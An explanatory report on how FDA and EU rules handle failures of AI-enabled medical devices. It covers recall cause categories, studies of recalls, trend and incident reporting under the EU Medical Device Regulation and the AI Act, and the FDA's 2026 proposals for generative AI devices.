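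Detecting a small change takes many patients. Suppose the true rate of disease among patients with a score of 80% falls from 80% to 75%. Among 100 such patients, five fewer would have the disease, which is barely more than the usual chance variation of four. Among 1,000, 50 fewer would have it, while chance variation would be only about 13. A large hospital may see that many patients in a few months, but a small one may need years. Rare diseases and small groups of patients take even longer.

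When monitoring detects a fall in accuracy, it gives an investigator the dates and places that device reports often lack. If accuracy dropped in one hospital in the week it installed a new scanner, the investigator would check the scanner first. If it dropped everywhere on the day of a software update, the maker can restore the earlier version and see whether accuracy recovers.

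## Recalls of AI devices and the causes recorded for them

A recall means that a firm has accepted that its product has a problem and has started to deal with it, whereas a device report records only a suspicion. The FDA's public record of each recall includes a cause, but this is usually a broad category such as "software design". Some of the recalls concern batteries, locks or lubricating grease instead of the trained model. The records are therefore less informative about how makers explain the failures of AI devices, although they ought to be the best source.

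### What counts as a recall

A firm's removal or correction of a product is a recall only if the product violates the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action, such as seizing it. The FDA's *Device Recall Overview* excludes market withdrawals, in which a firm removes a product over a minor violation or none. A software update is a recall if it corrects a serious violation, but not if it only improves a lawful product. Firms may therefore correct some of a model's errors through updates that never appear in the recall records.

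*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the recall procedure. A maker that removes or corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes. In class I, the device will probably cause death or serious harm, as when blood pump catheters pierced patients' hearts. In class II, any harm is likely to be temporary, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, harm is unlikely, as with a wrong expiry date on a package. Devices themselves are numbered in the opposite order, with class III the riskiest.

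The FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers found the problem in 96% of these recalls, and the FDA found it in nearly all the rest. The agency last ordered a recall in 1992.

Each public recall record has one field where the manufacturer describes what went wrong in a sentence or two, and another, called "FDA Determined Cause", that uses a fixed list of categories. Despite the name, the FDA mostly checks the manufacturer's own analysis. Chen and colleagues add that most manufacturers' statements of the cause already match the FDA's categories, because both use the industry's standard terms.

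The FDA can change the cause it has recorded for a recall until it terminates the recall. It terminates a recall when it decides that the maker has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the affected products. A maker could meet that test without ever finding out why the device failed. The duty to investigate the failure comes from the quality-system rules.

### The causes recorded for 162 recalls

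Chen and colleagues compared 162 recalls of AI devices with two groups of recalls of other devices that had come through the 510(k) route. The first group contains all recalls of those other devices, and the second contains only those related to software.

| Recorded cause | AI devices (162 recalls) | Software-related (9,639 recalls) | All 510(k) devices (43,100 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
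| Under investigation by firm | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Process control | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Process design | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 1% | 12% | 16% |
| Unknown or undetermined by firm | 0% | 1% | 1% |

As expected, "software design" is a far more common recorded cause for AI devices than for 510(k) devices in general, many of which contain no software. The comparison with software-related recalls is more relevant but less reliable. The researchers put a recall in that group if the word "software" appeared in certain fields, including the recorded cause. The group therefore includes every "software design" recall but omits recalls of computerized devices whose records don't mention software. If it covered all devices that run on software, the share of recalls attributed to "software design" would probably be lower than 32%.

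The 23% still under investigation could mean that failures of AI devices take longer to explain, or that the recalls are newer. Most AI devices reached the market recently, so their makers have had less time to investigate than the makers in a comparison group that goes back decades.

None of the 162 AI device recalls had a cause recorded as unknown, but the sample is too small for this to mean much. In the full 510(k) group, 411 of 43,100 recalls (0.95%) had an unknown cause. At that rate, 162 recalls would include one or two. If the recalls were independent, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.0095)¹⁶², or about 21%. At the lower rate for software-related recalls, it would be about 42%.

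The recalls are not independent either. According to the law blog Health Law Advisor, when a company expands a recall to more products, the FDA enters the expansion as a separate recall, so one fault can add several identical causes to the total. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 113 recalls of 40 AI devices. One device accounted for 27 of them, and the five most-recalled devices accounted for more than half. If Chen's sample is similar, the 37 recalls "under investigation" might come from only a few incidents.

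The table indicates that makers of AI devices very often attribute recalls to software design and rarely, if ever, record that they could not find the cause. It cannot show whether they understand their failures better or worse than other makers.

### A wrong heart measurement and a software bug

Caption AI, a program for ultrasound machines, estimates ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pumped out with each beat. Doctors use this number to diagnose and treat heart failure. In May 2021 the maker, Caption Health, began a recall because version 1.2.0 could estimate it incorrectly.

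According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021), a fault "results in unintended video frames being included" in the analysis. This could make both the ejection fraction and the image quality score wrong, so a doctor who relied on the quality score to catch bad estimates might have missed some.

Caption Health phoned its customers on 19 May and emailed them the next day. It asked them to review every ejection fraction carefully until it had updated their systems, and promised more details within days. The recall covered 15 systems in five states. The FDA classified it as class II, recorded the cause as "Software design" and terminated it on 31 January 2023, about 20 months after it began.

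The public record does not mention a complaint, so the problem may have been found through a doctor, a patient's injury or the company's own tests. It gives no count of wrong estimates and no typical size of error. It mentions a coming update but includes no results showing that the update worked, though Caption Health may have had good evidence in its own files. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) raises the broader question of what evidence proves that the maker of a recalled AI device has fixed the fault when the device returns to the market.

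Still, the stated reason does explain the wrong output: the software analysed frames it should have left out. An engineer could test this by running the same video with and without the extra frames and comparing both results with an expert's measurement. If removing the frames made the estimate accurate, the engineer would have found a cause without a mechanistic explanation, but would not know why the software had picked those frames. A programmer could probably find the mistake by reading the code if ordinary code chose them, but if another trained model did, the investigation would have to start again with that model.

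RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, was recalled for a more ordinary fault, which the FDA lists as a "software bug". The program can use a trained model to outline organs and tumours on a scan, and the user can then modify an outline, for example by expanding it to leave a safety margin. If the user applied one of three geometrical functions to an outline the model had drawn, the result was incorrect. A planner who relied on it could have misjudged the radiation dose.

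The maker, RaySearch, could specify exactly which steps led to the error. A programmer can repeat those steps, correct the code and confirm that the new result is geometrically right. RegDataLab's *Z-2039-2023 Class II Terminated*, a copy of the FDA's data, shows that the recall covered five systems and ran from January 2021 to July 2023. Since a recall for an easily described bug took two and a half years to close, a long recall doesn't mean that the maker could not explain the failure.

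### Whether "software design" is a cause

The FDA uses the same category for very different faults. In February 2025, customers of MIM Software, which makes programs for viewing medical images, received a notice about an error in the standardized uptake value, a measurement that helps doctors judge how active a tumour is. If a user combined two images with different fields of view, the program could show a maximum value that was too high. The FDA recorded this error in an ordinary calculation as "Software design", the same category it used for Caption AI.

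The category places the fault in the design, which every copy shares, so replacing individual units would not help. It also helps the FDA see which stage of development leads to the most recalls. But under the Global Harmonization Task Force's guidance, an investigator must describe how the cause led to the bad outcome, and a category does not contain that explanation. At best, the maker's stated reason provides it, as it does for Caption AI.

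None of the 42 causes in Chen's table refers to training data, model errors or drift, although makers can cite AI training as a cause in an injury report. A maker that finds its model misses too many tumours, but cannot tell why, can truthfully choose "software design" because the model is part of the software's design. The recall will then look as well explained as MIM Software's. The categories don't show how many of the 68 "software design" recalls involved model failures that the maker could not explain.

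The stated reasons are more useful, though some describe only the symptom. Lin and colleagues summarize one recall, of a device they do not name, as "low sensitivity, resulting in delays in diagnosis and treatment". Of the recalls they list, this one sounds most like a model that simply performed badly, but a faulty sensor or a wrong setting could have the same effect.

In October 2025, the maker of DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, began a recall because some units might not meet specifications and could give incorrect results. RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* lists 343 units, of which nine were affected. If all the units ran the same locked model, a fault in the model would have affected all of them. That only nine were affected suggests a problem with those units, perhaps in their hardware or calibration.

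Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public databases lack comprehensive information on software faults, drift and how makers verify their products internally. They plan to study the stated reason for each recall, which should be more informative than another count of categories.

### Which AI devices makers recall

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events for 60 of them (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events, and delays or losses of function for 44.

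About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate an earlier study had reported for all 510(k) devices. Timing could explain part of this, because a device cleared in 2023 had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Using a method that allows for such short histories, Lee and colleagues calculated that 3.4% of devices would have had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk was therefore about twice as high in the first year as in each of the next two, and it fell further after that. Early recalls are a real pattern, and they fit the idea that some faults appear only when a device is used on ordinary patients in ordinary hospitals.

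At the end of the study, 59% of the recall events were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. GAO found that the FDA lacked the staff to meet its three-month goal for terminating recalls, so some may have stayed open only because the agency had not finished the paperwork, even though the makers had fixed the devices.

Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch products too quickly.

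Another possible explanation is the hardware. The analysis did not adjust for whether a device was a program or a whole machine, and large companies make many of the scanners that count as AI devices because one of their functions uses a model. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did include this difference in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of the programs sold on their own. After adjustment for other features, a combined device was more than four times as likely to have a recall at any given time (hazard ratio 4.45). This was the largest association in the study, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model) from 1.92 to 10.66.

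The list compiled by Lin and colleagues includes AI devices recalled for reasons unrelated to the AI. One maker recalled its device because of low battery life, another because a probe handle could crack, and another because lubricating grease could leave dots on images of the head. The share of AI devices with a recall is therefore not a failure rate for trained models.

The evidence on clinical testing is weaker in Ren's study than in Lee's. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, devices whose records lacked information about such studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a feature as a risk if the probability of a higher hazard was at least 80%. The two studies do not prove that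 clinical testing prevents recalls, though it may well do so.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that problems with how people use a device most often triggered recalls, but they did not check whether these problems were the reason for the recalls. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 had a recall. Some of the reports were safety notices that makers had issued in Europe to announce corrective action. A maker that corrects a device in Europe will often recall it in the United States for the same fault, so these notices may be a sign of the recall rather than its cause.

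Grasel and colleagues trained a model to predict recalls from the features of about 1,300 AI devices, 59 of which had been recalled. On devices set aside for testing, the model ranked a recalled device above a non-recalled one about 96% of the time. This figure is probably too high, because the data on recalled and non-recalled devices came from different files with different columns, and the researchers used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The prediction model may partly have learned to recognize filled-in entries.

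All of these studies depend on someone having noticed a fault. Some harms become visible only when researchers compare the health of patients treated with and without the device over time, and makers have seldom done this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three trials measured results that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

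The true number may be somewhat higher, because the search relied largely on links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed trials the summaries do not mention. Abulibdeh and colleagues also caution that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean the FDA's oversight was deficient. But if a model gives accurate readings that lead doctors to make worse decisions, its maker is unlikely to learn this from complaints, and the device may never appear in the recall data.

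### Fixes that need no explanation

A maker that cannot explain a model's error still has several ways to protect patients.

| Fix | What the maker does | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the version | Stops its use, or restores an earlier version | Patients lose its benefits, and the earlier version may have errors of its own |
| Narrow the use | Excludes the patients, equipment or functions linked to the failures | The excluded patients have no device, and users may overlook the limit |
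| Change the threshold | Makes the model raise an alarm at a lower or higher score | Fewer missed cases usually mean more false alarms, and the reverse |
| Retrain the model | Adds training examples like the cases it got wrong | The new version may fail on other cases |
| Warn users | Tells them when to distrust or check the output | The errors continue, and users have to catch them |

Withdrawing a version is the surest way to stop its errors. In January 2022 the firm behind CARA, a program that analyses images of the retina, told its one affected customer to stop using a version whose AI features might lack authorization. According to the FDA record, only version 1.2.1 was cleared for sale. The recall concerned authorization, so nobody had to explain a wrong output, and a cleared version already existed. A maker that withdraws a version because of an unexplained error can return to an earlier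 one only if that version is lawful and safe enough to use, whether or not the maker has an authorized change plan.

A maker can narrow a device's use without knowing why it fails, as long as it knows where the failures occur. MIM Software's customers could keep using the program if they avoided the faulty tool or opened an unaffected version. A trained model might be restricted to certain age groups or scanner brands. The maker can find these limits by comparing error rates across such groups, but some failures will continue if it sets the limits incorrectly.

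Changing the threshold takes the least work, but its effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model detects 40 of them while raising 95 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it might detect 45 but raise 190 false alarms. This halves the number of missed patients but doubles the number of healthy people sent for more tests. Each patient's score stays the same, so if the model gives a large tumour a score close to zero, a threshold low enough to catch it would set off the alarm for almost everyone.

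Retraining is the only one of these fixes that can change those scores, so only retraining may enable the model to detect the cases it missed. It also carries the most risk of new errors. The maker does not know why the old version failed, so it cannot be sure which similar cases to test.

Warnings are quick, and a maker can combine them with a slower repair, as Caption Health did when it asked doctors to check every estimate until the update arrived. But a doctor who has to measure each heart by hand gains little from an automatic measurement. The FDA can also warn about a whole type of device. In April 2022, in its letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, it reminded doctors of the intended use of software that flags suspected blockages of large arteries in the brain, a common cause of stroke. In July 2023 the agency added a new study of how well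 such devices perform and left its recommendations unchanged.

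## How the European Union investigates serious incidents

In the European Union, a manufacturer must investigate a serious incident under the supervision of a national authority, which can intervene or open its own inquiry. Articles 83 to 90 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU Medical Device Regulation, set out the procedure. They use the phrase "root cause" only once, in a rule on combining reports of similar incidents. The manufacturer's duties to report an incident and protect patients start before it has found a cause.

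### The surveillance plan

The maker of the class IIb software that marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays must write a post-market surveillance plan and keep it in the technical file. It must then collect data on the device's performance and safety "actively and systematically" throughout the device's lifetime, rather than just wait for complaints. It uses the data to reassess benefits and risks, revise the instructions, detect trends and decide whether the device needs corrective action.

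The Regulation requires surveillance to suit the type of device and its risk class, but does not specify which data to collect on a trained model. One manufacturer might ask ten hospitals to compare the software's marks with patients' final diagnoses every three months. Another might review complaints and published studies. Only the first is likely to notice if accuracy falls after a hospital buys new scanners.

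The maker of a device in class IIa or higher, which includes nearly all diagnostic software, also writes a periodic safety update report that summarizes the data and gives reasons for any corrective action. The report must include the volume of sales, an estimate of how many people use the device and their characteristics, and, "where practicable", how often they use it. No such figure is public for TruDi, which makes the rise in its injury reports hard to interpret. The maker updates the report at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for those in class IIa. Notified bodies and authorities can read it, but these articles do not require the maker to publish it.

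### When a wrong output becomes a serious incident

The Regulation defines an incident as a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. Inadequate instructions, undesirable side-effects and user errors that stem from the device's design also count. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Because indirect harm counts, the definition covers diagnostic software, which usually harms a patient only through a doctor's decision. Near misses can count too, so if the software fails to detect a severe pneumonia and a radiologist happens to catch it, the maker may still have to report the error.

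The main guidance on these terms is MDCG 2023-3, a set of questions and answers from the committee of national device regulators. The current version is the second revision, from January 2025. It makes only minor clarifications, according to Van Garsse (2025) in *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*. The committee has also written guides for particular products. The first five, listed in *MDCG Guidance* on the website of SÚKL, the Czech regulator, cover cardiac ablation, coronary stents, implanted heart devices, breast implants and a type of surgical mesh. These guides are of little help to makers of trained models, who have to apply the general definitions themselves.

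It is unclear whether a maker must report a death caused by an error it predicted. Suppose the maker records in the technical file that its software misses 10% of pneumonia cases, and a patient dies after one of those misses. Article 87 exempts expected side-effects from individual reporting if the maker has documented and quantified them and follows them through trend reports. A missed pneumonia is not ordinarily called a side-effect, and the device Regulation has no exception for expected erroneous results like the one in Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the parallel law for laboratory tests. The safer reading is therefore that the maker must report the death. Article 87 also requires makers to report an incident when they are uncertain whether it is reportable.

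| Event | Latest date for the maker's report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days after the maker learns of it |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are shorter than the 30 days that American makers usually have. The maker must report if a link between its device and the harm is reasonably possible, even if it has not established that the device caused the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

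Hospitals, doctors and patients can also report to the national authority. The Regulation requires EU countries to encourage such reports. It does not oblige hospitals to report, but national law may. The authority passes the report to the maker. If the maker does not consider the incident serious, it must explain why, and the authority can overrule that judgment.

Under the Regulation, the authority can agree to accept periodic summaries of similar serious incidents in place of individual reports if the maker has identified the root cause or already taken action in the field, or if the incidents are "common and well documented". A maker could meet the last condition for a model whose errors it has counted but never explained.

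### Trend reports, which need no cause

Under Article 88, a manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects, even if it does not know the cause. The authority can assess the trend and require the manufacturer to act. Trend reporting suits trained models because a single false alarm is weak evidence of a fault.

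The maker chooses the statistical method and the observation period in its surveillance plan. Suppose the maker of the pneumonia software expects 20 incidents a month in which a false alarm leads to an unnecessary second X-ray. If these incidents are independent and hospitals use the software at a steady rate, the monthly number will vary by chance around 20. The maker must decide what monthly number should trigger a report.

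| Monthly trigger | Chance of at least one false trigger in a year with no real change | Chance that one month's count triggers a report after a real rise to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 or more incidents | 34% | 60% |
| 32 or more incidents | 9% | 38% |

The lower trigger corresponds to the usual 5% significance level for a single month. Since the maker checks every month, it has about a one-in-three chance in a year of reporting a trend that does not exist. The higher trigger avoids most of these false reports but will often take longer to detect a real problem. The Regulation does not specify how to balance false reports against delay, so makers of similar software could set very different triggers.

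A maker must report a statistically significant rise in incidents only if they could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and have led or could lead to risks that are unacceptable given the benefits. A maker could therefore conclude that a real increase in false alarms is too unimportant to report.

The larger weakness, as with American reports, is that makers can count only the incidents they know about. Makers that compare outputs with final diagnoses can detect drift, and may then have to treat the drop in performance as an incident. But Article 88 does not require them to measure accuracy this way.

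### Preserving a model that keeps changing

After reporting a serious incident, the maker must investigate without delay and cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 89, it must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the device, or a sample of the batch, in a way that may affect later study of the causes. With a mechanical device, this rule helps preserve evidence that an engineer might destroy by sawing open the only broken pump.

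A locked model is easier to preserve than a pump, because the maker can copy it exactly and test the copy as often as it likes. But an ordinary update can overwrite the model. Suppose the pneumonia software runs on the maker's own servers and serves 200 hospitals. A patient dies on Monday, and on Wednesday the maker installs a new version that it scheduled weeks earlier. If nobody saved the old version, investigators can no longer reproduce the error. On a literal reading, the maker has not broken the rule, because the update was not an investigation.

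Under the Regulation, a model update meant to reduce the risk of another serious incident is a "field safety corrective action". The maker must report it to the authority before carrying it out, unless the case is urgent. The authority is therefore more likely to hear in advance about such an update than about a routine one, although both can erase the version that failed.

An adaptive model may have changed by the time the hospital reports the death, without anyone deciding to update it. If the model learns from every image it receives, an engineer who reruns the patient's X-ray on the live system also changes it. Article 89 covers this case directly, and the engineer should use a copy with learning switched off. But the investigation also needs a copy of the model as it was on the day of the death, and these articles do not explicitly require the maker to have saved one.

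Makers can solve much of this problem in advance by archiving every released version with its settings and asking hospitals to keep the input and output of any case that goes wrong. For a model that adapts every day, the maker could save a copy each week, along with the data the model learned from in between. An engineer could then rebuild an approximate version of the model for any day.

### The authority's assessment and the safety notice

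The national authority assesses the incident, together with the maker if possible, and can demand any documents it needs for the assessment. Causality is only one of several criteria, which also include how likely the problem is to recur, how easily someone would detect it, how often people use the device, how severe the harm is and how much patients benefit. The authority can therefore find a risk unacceptable even if the maker has not explained the failure.

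The authority then judges whether the maker's remedy is adequate. A field safety corrective action can be any step that prevents or reduces the risk of a serious incident, including a warning, even if it does not remove the cause of the failure. But the authority must take account of the principle of inherent safety, under which a maker should reduce risks through the device's design before relying on warnings. If retraining the pneumonia model would protect patients much better than adding a warning to the instructions, the authority has grounds to ask for more.

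A single fault in a model can affect every country where hospitals use that model. If one hospital in each of five countries reports a missed case, each national authority has only one report. Under Article 89, authorities concerned about a cluster of incidents in more than one country must coordinate their assessments. The authority in the maker's home country usually leads. Under Article 90, the European Commission and the member states must also monitor the EU's incident data for patterns that may reveal new risks.

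After its investigation, the maker sends the authority a final report with its findings, conclusions and any corrective actions it will take. The Regulation does not specify what the report must contain if the maker has found no cause.

Users receive a different document, the field safety notice. It must identify the device, explain the reasons for the action "without understating the level of risk", and tell users what to do. Unless the matter is urgent, the authority can comment on a draft. The maker has to describe the malfunction and its dangers but not the underlying cause. For a fault like the one in Caption AI, the maker could mention the unintended video frames without explaining why the software selected them.

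### What the AI Act adds

One reason for the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* web page, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision. The Act requires better records and more monitoring for AI devices, but it does not require the maker to explain the model's internal workings after an incident.

| Duty | What it adds for AI devices | When it takes effect for them |
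|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | Automatic records of events while the system runs | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Data on whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | In practice, 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights | In practice, 2 August 2028 |

Makers of AI devices appear to have no duties yet under Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, on monitoring and incident reports. Both articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the omnibus that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rule on logs. But the articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes AI devices high-risk does not apply until August 2028. Devices already on sale by then can stay outside the duties on logs, monitoring and incident reports for longer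 if their design does not change significantly.

Logs could show an investigator when the software ran and whether an error message appeared. Article 12 of the AI Act requires systems to record events that help to identify risks and support monitoring. It specifies the log's contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, so a medical device's log might record a score without the image that produced it. The Act's minimum retention period is six months. If a doctor discovers a tumour a year after the software missed it, the hospital and the maker may have lawfully deleted the log.

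Article 72 of the AI Act resembles the surveillance duty in the device rules, and makers can combine the two systems. It also focuses on whether a device continues to meet the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness, which gives makers a stronger reason to measure drift directly. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission's new power to limit duties for AI devices does not extend to Article 72 or 73.

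For most high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But under paragraph 10, makers of AI medical devices have to report only the breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover harm to health (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*).

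If the pneumonia software misses a case and the patient dies, the maker reports the death under the device rules alone. The maker may also have to report under the AI Act, normally within 15 days, if the software misses pneumonia far more often in one ethnic group, though it is not obvious when unequal accuracy breaches the law. The authority that receives a report under the Act must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

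Article 73 contains almost the same rule on preserving evidence as the device Regulation. The maker must inform the authorities before altering the AI system, as part of an investigation, in a way that may affect later study of the causes. Like the device rule, it refers to alterations made as part of an investigation, which leaves the same doubt about whether it covers routine updates. The omnibus gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over some other systems, such as ordering a company to explain its system and retain data. But it excludes AI devices from the Office's supervision, even if the maker also built the general-purpose model that the device uses.

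The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September, through a consultation notice titled *AI Act* (2025). Companies could comment until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* still listed the guidance among the documents for 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

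The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents under the AI Act is useful for trained models because it treats poor performance as a possible malfunction. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples include misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. A maker could therefore recognize a drop in accuracy as an incident without finding a defect in the software.

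Britain, which is outside both EU laws, has been testing ways to monitor AI devices. In 2024 its device regulator, the MHRA, launched a trial programme called the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies on problems that existing rules do not solve well. One of the first participants, Newton's Tree, worked on software that monitors AI devices used in hospitals for drift. EU law requires surveillance but leaves the method largely to each maker. The Airlock lets the MHRA try out methods before it decides what to expect from all makers.

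### What outsiders can see

The EU's device database, EUDAMED, will eventually hold incident reports from all member states. Four of its six modules, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*. MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* says the public benefits by being able to see the devices on the EU market. Some older certificates may still be missing because they don't have to be registered until May 2027.

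The module for serious incidents is not among the first four. It will have no voluntary trial period, and Osborne Clarke expected companies to keep using national reporting systems until it is ready. BSI, a notified body, reported that the Commission expected to declare the module functional in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the Commission met that date, a six-month transition like the one for the first four modules would delay mandatory use until 2027. Until the data are in one place, the Commission will find it harder to spot the patterns that Article 90 requires it to look for.

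| Document | What it contains about the cause | Who must receive it or have access |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident report | What the maker knows by the deadline | National authority |
| Trend report | The increase in incidents, with no cause required | National authority |
| Final report | The maker's findings and conclusions | National authority |
| Periodic safety update report | Conclusions from surveillance and reasons for corrective action | Notified body and authorities |
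| Field safety notice | The malfunction and the reason for the action | Users and the public |

For now, outsiders depend mainly on field safety notices, which national authorities such as Germany's BfArM and Ireland's HPRA publish on their websites. A notice describes the affected device, the problem and what users should do. The final report, which would show how the maker investigated and how sure it was of the cause, goes to the authority rather than the public. In the United States, the public can read individual device reports, though these are incomplete. In Europe, an AI device could be the subject of many incident reports and a long investigation, but there would be no public safety notice if the maker took no action in the field.

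## The FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI devices

Most AI devices on the US market do one narrow job. A tumour detector, for example, scores mammograms, so its maker can define the inputs it accepts and measure how often it is wrong. A generative model can respond to almost any request with new text, images or other content, so its maker cannot test every conversation a patient might have with it.

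The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, is the agency's first broad attempt to work out how to regulate these devices. The FDA is considering whether to evaluate them somewhat as examiners evaluate doctors, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

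### Why generative models strain the device rules

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned that these devices accept open-ended inputs, produce varying outputs, perform several subtasks and change over time. A program that writes up a consultation might have to transcribe speech, pick out the relevant symptoms and compose a note, and it could go wrong at any step. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, describing the FDA's concerns, gives the example of a summary that includes a diagnosis nobody discussed.

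Varying outputs make a failure harder to reproduce. Many generative models choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently even if their weights haven't changed. If a device gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 answers to a patient's question, an engineer who repeats the question ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing that advice. The engineer would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Makers can reduce this problem by recording the settings that control the random choices, if the model's supplier lets them.

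Many device makers will build on another company's foundation model. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), that model can affect which requests the device refuses, what content it allows and how it formats its answers. The device maker may also have no control over updates, so a device could pass all its tests and later behave differently because the supplier changed the model.

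### From the advisory committee to the discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met for the first time on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices. According to RAPS, the members debated whether the FDA, manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for these products. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance probably mattered more than national rules, because "value sets are often local".

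The disagreement continued after the meeting. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices.

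The FDA has authorized well over 1,300 AI devices, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that none on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an apparent exception. On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a large language model, which generates text, under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may define generative AI differently, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates behind it. By early December 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized a generative device with more freedom than UpDoc's.

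Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the FDA took years to issue the main guidance and meanwhile made policy through individual decisions. For example, Covington says the FDA authorized the first change plans in 2020, well before Congress gave them an explicit legal basis. The first few authorizations of generative devices may likewise set the standard for later ones.

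### Ranking devices by risk

The FDA suggests placing each generative function on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. At successively higher levels, it directs the user to do something, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output.

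Innolitics describes two of the FDA's examples in which the software only provides information: advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. In two other examples the software acts without supervision, and prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. With less human oversight, a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient.

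The FDA would judge what the software does in practice, so an instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor." The agency would assess whole conversations because one that starts with general information can turn into advice. It would count both too little and too much caution as errors, since a program that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

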